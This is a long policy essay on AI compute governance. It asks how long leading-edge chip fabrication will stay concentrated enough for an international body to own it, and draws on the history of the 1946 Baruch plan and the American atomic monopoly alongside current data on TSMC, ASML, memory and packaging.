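# How Long Leading-Edge Chip Fabrication Will Stay Concentrated Enough for International Ownership

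## What international ownership would need to stay concentrated

Leading-edge chip fabrication is the manufacture of computer chips with the most advanced process in volume production at a given date. In 2026 that means what the industry calls the 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes. Very few companies can do it. TSMC of Taiwan makes about nine-tenths of the world's advanced processors, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only firm that sells the machines needed to print the finest patterns. AI developers need advanced chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands, so some writers on AI governance have suggested that an international body own the factories, or fabs, that make them. Such a body would control AI chips only while nobody outside it could make enough of their own. How long that lasts depends first on what counts as enough, and then on who is building rival plants and how fast.

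The model is an American proposal from March 1946. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, recommended an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant able to turn them into bomb material. Nations and private firms would do the safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence from the Authority.

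The board was advising a State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson, according to Atomic Archive's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). It preferred ownership to inspection because violations would be easier to identify. In Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board argues that an inspector who visits lawful mines has to work out what each one is for. If only the Authority may mine, any other mine is a violation: "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." The board also thought the whole process, from mining to making a bomb, was too large to hide. The plan failed, and the American atomic monopoly behind it ended in 1949.

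Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, revive the 1946 plan under the name International Monopoly, with the supply chain for advanced chips in place of uranium. They expect it to need less intrusive monitoring than a treaty that leaves the chips in national hands, because nobody would have to check what each government was training. They concede in a footnote that control of this kind may presume that "actors like China do not develop independent production capabilities." Much of the proposal depends on that assumption. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, and the causes she collects for the 1946 plan's failure are political: Cold War tension, sovereignty, secrecy and domestic manoeuvring. Whether the plants would have stayed few enough for international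 ownership to be meaningful is a separate question, and for chips, answering it starts with how they are made.

### From wafer to AI chip

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. One machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light onto it through a patterned plate. A developer washes away part of the coating, and another machine etches the uncovered material. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer, first to form the transistors and then to add the metal wires that connect them. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the process takes hundreds of steps, and contamination or a faulty machine can spoil a chip. The share of chips on a wafer that work is called the yield. A fab with a poor yield can still make working chips,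 but it makes fewer of them and each one costs more.

The processor is not useful for AI by itself, because it does arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips with wires running vertically through the silicon. Specialised memory makers produce the stacks in their own fabs. Packaging then joins the processor and memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a slab that carries signals between them. Nvidia's H100, its most advanced chip of 2024, has one processor and six memory stacks, of which the common versions use five.

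These three inputs are not equally scarce. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. An international body that bought only the processor fabs would therefore acquire plants that mostly make other products, such as phone chips, and would leave HBM, one of the two scarcest inputs, in private hands. A country outside the agreement also needs all three inputs, and the scarcest one limits its output.

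Plans that stop short of ownership also rely on this supply chain being narrow. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a draft treaty under which inspectors would monitor the plants. According to its notes, the chain is easy to watch and hard to copy in secret. The difficulty of copying it secretly matters less if a large state builds its own chain openly, which is the case to worry about.

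### What the light can print

Lithography sets a limit on how fine a pattern a fab can print in one exposure. Engineers usually state the limit as a half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The wavelength is that of the light, and the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k1 covers everything else engineers can improve, such as how the light strikes the mask. ASML's *The Rayleigh criterion* gives 0.25 as the physical minimum for k1.

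Immersion DUV, the older of the two methods used for advanced chips, uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres. A thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, above the limit of 1 in air. With k1 at 0.28, close to the floor of 0.25, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nanometres. EUV, the newer method, uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres and, in the machines that most fabs run, a numerical aperture of 0.33. With an easier k1 of 0.3, the half-pitch is 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 12 nanometres. Even at the k1 floor, immersion DUV reaches only about 36 nanometres, so better engineering cannot close the gap in a single exposure.

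A fab can get round the limit by multi-patterning, which means printing one layer in several passes, each offset from the last. A 2021 industry roadmap expected the tightest metal lines of a 5-nanometre process to repeat every 30 nanometres, a half-pitch of 15. EUV can print that in one pass. Immersion DUV would need about three, and each extra pass brings more etching and another chance to misalign the pattern. The analyst Samirul Ariff Othman told Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, that the additional steps can mean more defects and lower yields than with EUV. EUV reaches its own limit a generation later, at 3 nanometres, where the same roadmap put the tightest lines at a half-pitch of 12 and TSMC had to use multi-patterned EUV. In *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, James explains that the company went back to single exposures for some layers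 in a cheaper variant and lost some density as a result.

So the formula does not rule out making advanced chips without EUV, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made 7-nanometre-class chips with immersion DUV alone. But a country without EUV gets less output, because more passes per layer mean fewer wafers a month from each machine, and more errors mean fewer good chips on each wafer.

### Why process names mislead

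The "5" in 5-nanometre does not refer to the size of any part of the chip. According to WikiChip, the names once followed a rule. Each new generation shrank the spacing of gates and wires to about 0.7 of its old value in each direction, so 10 became 7 and 7 became 5. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly a half, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. The dimensions have not always shrunk along with the names. TechInsights' *Nanometer Nonsense* reports that the first chip sold as a product of TSMC's 4-nanometre process had the same critical dimensions as TSMC's 5-nanometre chips, and that analysts could find no difference between Samsung's 4LPX process and its earlier 5LPE. Even a real advance may not shrink every part of the chip. According to James, the memory cells inside the processor are no smaller in TSMC's N3E process than in its 5-nanometre process.

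A report that a fab has "reached 5 nanometres" is therefore weak evidence until someone has opened the chip and measured it, and the process name does not indicate yield. Using the leading edge to date the end of the concentration could also mislead, because AI chips do not use the very newest process. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips on versions of TSMC's 4-nanometre process, Google's sixth TPU and Amazon's Trainium2 on 5-nanometre, and only a few 2025 designs on 3-nanometre. A rival trying to match the AI chips of 2025 could aim for a process one or two generations behind the leading edge.

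### Three tests of "concentrated enough"

The most familiar test is the first-production date, when a producer outside the leading group first makes a comparable product. People usually date the end of the American atomic monopoly this way. Production share is the fraction of the world's new AI computing power that a producer makes in a year. Sufficient quantity is the number of chips needed to train the kind of model an agreement is meant to prevent. The consultants of 1946 reasoned about reactors in terms of quantity. They were willing to license research reactors to nations because even a dozen in one country would yield too little material for a bomb.

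The window is the period in which owning the plants of a few firms would give control of nearly all advanced AI chip production. The tests can give different dates for its end, and a hypothetical producer shows how far apart those dates can be.

Suppose the international body owns plants that make 15 million leading AI chips a year, and a country outside the agreement opens a small fab that processes 1,000 wafers a month. Each wafer has room for 60 processors, a quarter of them work, and each working chip does half as much computing as a leading one. The fab makes 12,000 × 60 × 0.25, or 180,000 chips a year, equivalent in computing power to 90,000 leading ones. If these chips count as comparable to leading ones, the first-production date has arrived. But the fab's share of production is 0.6%, so by that measure concentration has hardly changed.

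Whether the country can make a sufficient quantity of chips depends on how many the forbidden model takes to train and on the supply of memory. If training takes 100,000 leading chips, the country can make the equivalent in about thirteen months. If it takes a million, the country needs eleven years, and the first chips would be long obsolete by then. With only enough HBM for 40,000 processors a year, the country's annual output is equivalent to 20,000 leading chips, and it would need five years to reach even the smaller total.

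The tests can also fail in the opposite order. Suppose a second country never matches the leading process but runs many fabs on an old one, making 10 million chips a year that each do a quarter of the work of a leading chip. This adds the equivalent of 2.5 million leading chips to the world's 15 million, giving the country one-seventh of production. An owner of the leading plants would then no longer control nearly all production, even though the second country's first-production date had not arrived.

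Real figures for sufficient quantity vary as widely as the invented ones. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to IAPS, which also puts Nvidia's 2024 shipments of the stronger H100 at 1.5 to 2 million. The number of chips used for GPT-4 was less than 2% of those shipments, and the share would be smaller still after adjusting for the H100's greater strength. An agreement aimed at much larger models could tolerate far more outside production. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets a much lower threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, above which a cluster of chips comes under monitoring. That figure should not be used as a sufficient quantity, because nobody trains a frontier model on 16 chips.

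Any number an agreement picks will also become outdated. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in computer vision, the computing needed to train a given model halves every six months as algorithms improve. If the forbidden model followed the same course, the million chips of the invented case would shrink to 125,000 in eighteen months. The small fab would by then have made the equivalent of 135,000, so it would need a year and a half instead of eleven years. That rate comes from image recognition and may not carry over to the models an agreement would cover, but a slower one would still shorten the time a great deal. The number also depends on how long training lasts, because a developer can train the same model on fewer chips over more months.

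Reports on Chinese chips mostly give a lag instead of any of these quantities. Kwang and Lee, for instance, cite the research firm SemiAnalysis for the view that Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025, performed about as well as a three-year-old flagship phone. A lag describes a producer's best product and is a poor guide to its output. IAPS cites a study in which the performance of AI chips doubles every 28 months. At that rate, the small fab's chips, which do half the work of leading ones, are 28 months behind, and its share is 0.6%. A producer three years behind would make chips that do about 41% of the work. If it made as many chips as the owned plants do, its share would be nearly 30%, almost fifty times the small fab's, even though its chips are further behind.

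The two differ in the number of good chips, which grows slowly. Samirul says the challenge with China's home-built immersion machines has moved from "can China build one?" to whether it can make them reliably and reach competitive yields. The same is true of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that extra fabrication capacity takes years and many billions of dollars to build. A country that has just made its first AI chip would need a lot of that capacity, along with matching memory and packaging lines.

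## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity. The Soviet Union exploded its first on 29 August 1949. For the forty-nine months in between, the United States was the only country with the bomb. During that time American officials drew up a plan for international ownership, took it to the United Nations and failed to win agreement. Historians know what informed people expected of the monopoly at the time, so they can check those forecasts against what happened, which nobody can yet do for chips.

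### Seventeen months of diplomacy

Diplomacy began late because, before Hiroshima, almost nobody outside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, knew there was anything to negotiate about. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in December 1945, the General Assembly authorised it the next month, and Lilienthal's board of consultants first met on 23 January 1946 and finished its report on 16 March. The State Department published it on 28 March, according to a press notice on Atomic Archive.

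President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the plan. Baruch opened his speech on 14 June 1946 by telling the delegates that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). By then he had changed the plan. The board had wanted an international authority to mine and refine all uranium. Baruch left much of that work to private industry. The authority would own only activities "potentially dangerous to world security" and would inspect or license the rest. Baruch also wanted to strip the great powers of their veto over atomic matters, and he made a survey of Soviet resources the first step.

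The survey was a lot to ask of Moscow. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its technical progress and of its ore. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States gave up any of its own advantages. On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, which the Americans could not accept. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

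The diplomats had used about seventeen and a half months, a little over a third of the monopoly. Eight months passed before there was a detailed written plan, nearly three more before Baruch presented it, and the talks took the other six and a half. After the vote the United States remained the only atomic power for another thirty-two months, but it made little use of that time. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 Truman's administration had lost hope in international control and, like the Soviet side, was negotiating for propaganda. By mid-1947 Robert Oppenheimer, who had shaped the board's report more than anyone, was asking the new American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

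If the December vote had gone the other way, the authority would have taken over raw materials first, then the production plants, and the work on explosives last. The board expected its plan to reach "a reasonably full degree of operation in a period of years". The delegates did not know that the first Soviet test was only thirty-two months away, and the handover would have had to fit into that time. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946, within days of the vote. Under the board's rules, a national reactor of a kind that made bomb material was a violation in itself, so the new authority might have faced a violation from the start.

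### What the plan's authors expected

The board that wrote the plan said in its report (text on Atomic Archive) that the monopoly "could not be permanent". It acknowledged differences of opinion about how long other nations would need to catch up, but expected the situation to have "changed profoundly" within five to twenty years. The plan accepted the end of the monopoly from the outset. The board admitted that international control would speed the process, because the authority would need American knowledge and would spread its plants among several countries to keep a strategic balance.

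In a covering letter, Acheson's committee, whose members included Vannevar Bush, James Conant and General Leslie Groves, gave the Secretary of State a narrower estimate of the harm that revealing technical information during the talks would do. According to the State Department's printed text, the committee estimated that if a nation had the industry, scientists and ore to arm itself within five years, the first disclosures might shorten that period by as much as a year. It doubted that any nation other than Britain or Canada could manage so intensive a programme, and thought the disclosures would make no appreciable difference to a programme that took much longer than five years.

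The signatories disagreed about the Soviet timetable, and the letter may be a compromise. It presents five years as a case worth planning for, but a doubtful one. The Soviet Union tested its bomb three years and five months after the letter.

The board did expect one bottleneck, uranium ore, to last longer. It thought knowledge would spread and other countries would build plants, but only uranium could start a chain reaction, and it found no evidence that this would soon change. It wanted a system of control that would be valid "for the next decade or two", so it based the system on ore, the most durable bottleneck. Nearly eighty years later, proposals for owning chip plants similarly depend on finding the step that is hardest to copy. The board was right about the physics of uranium, and countries still cannot make a bomb without fissile material that comes from uranium or thorium. But its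 confidence applied to an authority with access to every country's deposits, and the United States never had that access.

### The forecasts

The earliest serious estimate of how long the monopoly would last was also one of the shortest. In September 1944 Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, and Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, wrote to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, about what would follow the war. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, they thought the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years. They also told Stimson that the United States could not keep a monopoly on the raw materials.

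Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory reached much the same figure. Their *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), known as the Franck Report after the physicist James Franck, warned that the bomb could not stay an exclusively American weapon "for more than a few years". In another passage, reproduced by the nuclear-policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2011), they estimated that after the first demonstration other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to match the Americans if they kept working hard. In a 1946 essay, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that any of several determined nations could build a bomb in about five years.

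Government officials tended to give wider ranges. In April, Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told Truman that no other nation could reach the American position "for some years" but that the country could not expect to hold it indefinitely. In September, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* put the Soviet bomb at least four and at most twenty years away. Another 1945 memorandum, in the files of the Department of State, gives the same range and calls it "fairly certain" that exclusive control would end within twenty years. Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gave various answers, but from November 1945 he usually said twenty years.

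Measured from the end of the war, the short forecasts were very accurate. The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after Trinity, just past the upper end of the Franck committee's three or four years, and two weeks before the four years in Stimson's September memorandum were up. Bethe and Seitz were off by a year or two. Bush and Conant look slightly too pessimistic if the count starts when they wrote, in September 1944, because their three or four years then ended in 1948 at the latest. Groves's forecast of twenty years pointed to 1965.

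The government's later estimates were no better, although it had had more time to collect evidence. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviets could not have a bomb before mid-1950 and that the "most probable" date was mid-1953. The first rival bomb was therefore still expected to be four years away, though the Franck committee had put it three or four years away in 1945. The CIA repeated its dates on 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test, before its analysts had learned of the explosion.

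In September 1945, 90% of Americans surveyed thought that other countries would soon have the bomb whatever the United States did about its secrets. By October 1947, about 60% believed that Russia was already making atomic bombs in quantity. Zaidi and Dafoe remark that the public was then about as wrong as Groves, the best-informed man in the country, but in the opposite direction.

### Why the long forecasts failed

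Groves had a reason for his twenty-year estimate that he could not give in public, which was that the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American agency, was buying up uranium abroad. In September 1944 he predicted that the Trust could control 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, and in December 1945 he claimed that it controlled 97% of world uranium output and 65% of the thorium supply. He believed that the Soviet Union had only poor ore, and that its engineers could not make the breakthrough in extraction techniques needed to use it quickly.

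Both claims covered only ore that was already being mined or known to be rich, not what a government could dig up if it ignored cost. The Soviet Union obtained uranium from Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, much of it from deposits that a commercial buyer would have passed over. The board had warned in 1946 that prospectors would find many sources beyond the known supplies. Even the 3% of output that the Trust did not control was not a meaningful limit, because a first bomb needs very little of the world's uranium. A high share of current production shows how dominant the owner is today, but not how much the excluded party could produce or how little it needs.

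The second mistake was to judge the Soviet bomb programme by the state of Soviet industry as a whole. Groves wrote in 1948 that the two countries' industries were "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". People in wartime Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Analysts added that the war had devastated the country, that occupying Eastern Europe was expensive, and that the Soviets could not pursue many parts of the project at once.

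Much of this was true of the Soviet economy but made little difference to the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report a calculation by Carl Shulman that Soviet national income in 1946 was about fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet programme was still a heavy burden, and one historian they cite, Vladislav Zubok, estimates that it cost more in absolute terms than the American one. But Stalin committed fully to it after August 1945, and he could move scientists, metal and electricity to it from the rest of the economy. The average quality of Soviet factories was therefore a poor guide to how soon the country could build a bomb. A similar doubt applies to forecasts that use the general quality of Chinese industry to predict when China will build EUV lithography machines, since insiders compare that programme with the Manhattan Project.

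Spying is the best-known explanation, and it was important. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the device of August 1949 was a close copy of it. The historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account of the Soviet project, reports that by the best estimates, the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, so espionage saved about one to three years. A Soviet bomb in 1952 would still have come a year before the CIA's most probable date and thirteen years before Groves's, so spying explains little of the error in the longest forecasts.

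The Soviets also learned much legally. Six days after Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the project had made the bomb. Groves supported publication, partly to justify the money he had spent and partly to define what people on the project were free to discuss. He did not expect it to help the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed. Groves later noticed that the first edition mentioned an unforeseen problem, the poisoning of the reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and cut the passage from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions and found the deletion. The report mainly showed which routes had worked, so a follower could avoid spending money on those that had not.

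Groves's twenty-year estimate survived as long as it did partly because few people could challenge it. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard all believed that the Soviet Union could find good ore and build a bomb fairly soon, but the project's secrecy rules kept them from making that case to the people who mattered. The ore-buying was also a state secret, so officials who doubted the estimate could not examine its main assumption. Truman's belief in early 1946 that the monopoly would last a long time came directly from Groves.

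That belief also affected the talks. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch and his advisers thought a breakdown would leave the United States dominant in atomic weapons for decades, and preferred that to further concessions. Had they expected a Soviet bomb in 1949, they would have had less to lose by compromising in 1946. It is far from certain that they would have offered a compromise, since the Franck committee's forecast was available and the administration did not act on it. Still, an owner that overestimates its lead will tend to bargain slowly, and will lose some of that lead in the process.

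### One bomb and an arsenal

After August 1949 the United States no longer had the only atomic bomb, but it still had nearly all of them. Its own stockpile had started very small. In January 1946 military planners chose seventeen Soviet cities as targets and asked for 98 bombs, with another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the country owned about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were. Production then rose quickly. The nuclear analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen have estimated the size of both stockpiles year by year:

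| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |

The Soviet figures are less certain than the American ones, and warhead counts leave out explosive power and whether either country could deliver the weapons. The counts still show clearly enough that the Soviet Union took decades to catch up. In 1949 it had about 0.6% of the two countries' warheads, the same as the hypothetical small fab's share of the world's AI chips. It still had under 8% in 1955, and its total did not pass the American one until 1978.

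The Soviets caught up much faster in the quality of their weapons than in the number. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952 and the Soviet Union tested its own in November 1955, so the technical lag shrank from four years for the atomic bomb to three. Between 1949 and 1955, however, the gap in numbers grew from 169 warheads to more than 2,200. The Franck committee had predicted that the Soviets would draw even in eight or ten years. That was roughly right for the best weapon each side could make but more than twenty years too early for the number of weapons, although the same scientists had predicted the date of the first Soviet test to within weeks.

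How many bombs would have been enough depends on their purpose. A state that wanted to make attacking it very dangerous could begin with a handful. American planners used a more demanding standard in 1946, when they calculated that destroying seventeen cities would take 98 bombs and that prudence called for twice as many. By that measure, the United States did not have enough until 1949 or 1950. The Soviet Union would have reached 98 during 1953 and 196 in 1955, four to six years after its first test and more than twenty years before parity. These dates are only rough, because attacking American cities with Soviet bombers posed different problems from attacking Soviet cities with American bombers.

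### Which date ended the chance of ownership

*you need to know about the baruch plan*, a forum post of June 2026, says that the negotiations ran until 1949 and that the window for agreement closed with the Soviet test. The commission itself lasted until 1952. The post's reading is a natural one, and the test did end the monopoly the plan had relied on. In 1946 the United States could offer to give up the only bombs in existence in return for everyone else's promise not to make any. After 1949 both sides would have had to surrender weapons, and neither could be sure that the other had handed over all of its plutonium. The test also prompted Washington to develop the hydrogen bomb, which made an agreement even less likely.

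But the chance was probably gone well before August 1949. Stalin had decided on his own bomb in 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. American support had faded by the summer of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several of its causes would each have been enough. If they are right, a monopoly lasting until 1965 would have given the diplomats more time but no agreement, and nobody was still pursuing one by the time of the Soviet test.

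Parity may be the decisive date for a different reason, which is that it could have made agreement easier. Zaidi and Dafoe consider this a distant possibility, since any staged plan between a country with bombs and a country without them favours one side at every stage. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, give the idea some support. They argue that the Soviets saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after each superpower could devastate the other. The treaty came a decade before the two warhead counts were equal, so equality in numbers was not what mattered. It left the five existing nuclear powers with their weapons, and it left reactors and enrichment plants in national hands rather than reviving international ownership, with inspections for countries that had promised not to build a bomb.

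The first Soviet test therefore marks the end of the opportunity for international ownership better than parity does. Only the monopoly could have made ownership simple, because while it lasted there was a single set of weapons plants to transfer, and parity came long after governments had stopped discussing the idea. The first test was so important because a bomb requires little fissile material. The Soviet Union could end the monopoly with less than 1% of the warheads because one working bomb was already a threat. A country would need to make many thousands of good AI chips to have anything comparable, so the equivalent of August 1949 for chips could come years after its first one works.

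## Who makes leading-edge chips and the machines behind them

An international body that wanted to own AI chip production in 2026 would have only a few companies to buy. TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States make leading-edge processors. ASML makes all the EUV machines in commercial use. Samsung, SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC also does most of the packaging for AI chips. All of these companies are based in the United States or in places allied or friendly to it. Estimates of how much each one makes vary widely, and the best-known figure needs checking.

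### What the 90 percent counts

Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) on processes below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the other 8%, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, published it with the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in April 2021. The data are from 2019, according to Statista's *Global semiconductor wafer fabrication capacity by type and location*. People often say that TSMC makes 90% or 92% of the world's most advanced chips, but the 92% covers all plants in Taiwan and measures how many wafers they could process.

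Writing "TSMC" for "Taiwan" makes little difference, because TSMC runs practically all the plants of this kind on the island. The date of the estimate matters more. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024), in which the two organisations repeated the exercise, put Taiwan's share of this capacity at 69% in 2022 and South Korea's at 31%.

Both counts leave out Intel because they cover only processes named below 10 nanometres. Intel's 10-nanometre process, later renamed Intel 7, packed transistors about as densely as TSMC's 7-nanometre process. Wider definitions make Taiwan look less dominant. The research firm TrendForce expected Taiwan to have 61% of production at 16 nanometres or finer in 2022, according to PC Gamer's *Taiwan continues to dominate the semiconductor industry*. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, which counts all logic capacity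 below 20 nanometres, put Taiwan at 1.55 million wafers a month (converted to the older 8-inch size) as of September 2025, the United States at 0.84 million and China at 0.39 million.

Sales are a better guide to what the plants currently make. Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026), using TrendForce's figures, reports that TSMC's revenue was $33.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* reports that 74% of TSMC's wafer revenue that quarter came from processes of 7 nanometres and below. If the same fraction applied to everything TSMC sold, its advanced revenue was about $25 billion. Samsung's contract business earned $3.4 billion from all its processes. Even if all of that came from advanced chips, TSMC had 88% of the two firms' combined advanced revenue. So "about nine-tenths"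 fairly describes TSMC's share of advanced chips made for outside customers at the end of 2025, though it excludes the processors Intel makes for itself.

TSMC's share may be higher still for AI chips. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis's finding that the newest accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026. AI chips take just under 60% of that process's output this year, and SemiAnalysis projects 86% in 2027. Epoch AI's 12% figure for 2025 covered advanced wafers in general. An owner of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines would soon have plants that make mostly AI chips. Samsung also has a small part of this business. ZDNet Korea's *'파운드리 2.0' 시대 활짝…TSMC 38%, 삼성전자 4%* (2026) links to a March headline about a new 4-nanometre chip for running trained models, which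 Samsung is to make for Nvidia.

### A measure of concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each firm's share of the market and add the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A single seller gives an index of 1, and a hundred equal sellers give 0.01. Squaring the market shares makes large firms count for much more than small ones. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 0.18. If TSMC makes 90% of leading-edge processors, Samsung 7% and Intel 3%, which fits the nine-tenths figure, the index is 0.81 + 0.0049 + 0.0009, or about 0.82. Three equal firms would give 0.33.

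The result depends on what the shares count:

| What the shares count | Date | TSMC or Taiwan | Samsung or South Korea | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic capacity below 10 nm, by location | 2019 | 92% | 8% | 0.85 |
| Logic capacity below 10 nm, by location | 2022 | 69% | 31% | 0.57 |
| Contract chipmaking revenue, all processes | 2024 | 64.4% | 9.4% | 0.43 |
| Contract chipmaking revenue, all processes | 2025 | 69.9% | 7.2% | 0.50 |
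| Contract chipmaking revenue, all processes | April–June 2026 | 72.5% | 5.9% | 0.54 |
| Chip manufacturing in a wider sense, by revenue | 2025 | 38% | 4% | at least 0.14 |

The capacity rows treat each country as a single firm. The revenue shares for 2024 and 2025 come from Evertiq, and TSMC's 72.5% comes from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives the other firms' shares for that quarter, from 5.4% for SMIC to 3.2% for GlobalFoundries of the United States. The last row comes from ZDNet Korea, which cites Counterpoint, another research firm. Counterpoint defines the market more broadly, including packaging, photomasks and companies that make their own chip designs.

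Judging by the two capacity rows, concentration fell, but it rose in the revenue rows. Samsung has struggled to win orders for the plants it has. Its contract revenue fell by 3.9% in 2025, while TSMC's rose by 36%. A customer shut out of TSMC could place orders at an underused fab elsewhere, so an international owner would have to consider capacity as well as sales. Buying TSMC alone would not be enough, even with 90% of the market.

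The index changes little when a small producer enters the market, which is a weakness for this purpose. If a country outside the agreement took 5% of production and the three existing firms shrank in proportion, the index would fall only from 0.82 to 0.74, which still looks like a near-monopoly. Yet 5% of the world's AI chips could be plenty to train a forbidden model.

### Machines, memory and packaging

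The index for EUV machines is 1. ASML had about 94% of the whole lithography market in 2024, and its Japanese rivals Canon and Nikon shared the rest, according to TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China's Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025). Inside an EUV machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, turning them into plasma that emits the light. The light has to travel entirely in a vacuum, and the machine has to use mirrors instead of lenses. Each machine has more than 100,000 components and weighs 180 tonnes.

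ASML makes only about 15% of the parts in its machines and buys the rest through a network of more than 5,150 suppliers. The hardest to replace is Zeiss of Germany, which makes the optics and supplies them only to ASML. In 2016 ASML paid €1 billion for 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that does this work. An international body that bought ASML would get only that minority stake and would have to negotiate separately for the rest. It would control new machines and the servicing of existing ones, but the EUV machines already in use would still belong to the chipmakers.

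TrendForce gives two reasons why a rival to ASML would struggle to enter the market. ASML's customers run millions of wafers through its machines, and ASML uses the resulting data to improve the next model. Fabs are also reluctant to mix brands, because small differences in calibration shift one layer against the next and lower the yield. This reluctance does more to protect ASML's sales than to keep chip fabrication concentrated enough for international ownership, because a government that cannot buy from ASML may accept the lower yield.

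Other equipment is only slightly less concentrated. Varadarajan and colleagues count more than 50 types of machine in a fab. Three companies, two American and one Japanese, hold 70–80% of the market for tools that deposit material on the wafer and tools that remove it.

SK Hynix has led in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for most of the AI boom, with Samsung and Micron behind it. With only three sellers, the market's concentration index must be at least one-third, however they split sales. The Decoder reports that HBM needs roughly three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, and that the next generation, HBM4, could need nearly four times as much. Each HBM4 stack also sits on a logic chip, the base die, so memory makers now need advanced processor lines as well. Evertiq reports that Samsung's contract chipmaking business makes the base dies for Samsung's own memory.

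Conventional packaging has more producers than any other stage. Varadarajan and colleagues estimate that Taiwan and mainland China together have nearly 60% of the world's assembly, testing and packaging capacity. Conventional work accounts for $51 billion of a $95 billion market, and its low margins and need for labour keep it in lower-cost countries. Conventional plants cannot simply switch to joining AI processors to their memory, where TSMC's CoWoS has a long lead. Varadarajan and colleagues think advanced packaging plants could follow new fabs to the United States.

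### How more than twenty firms became three

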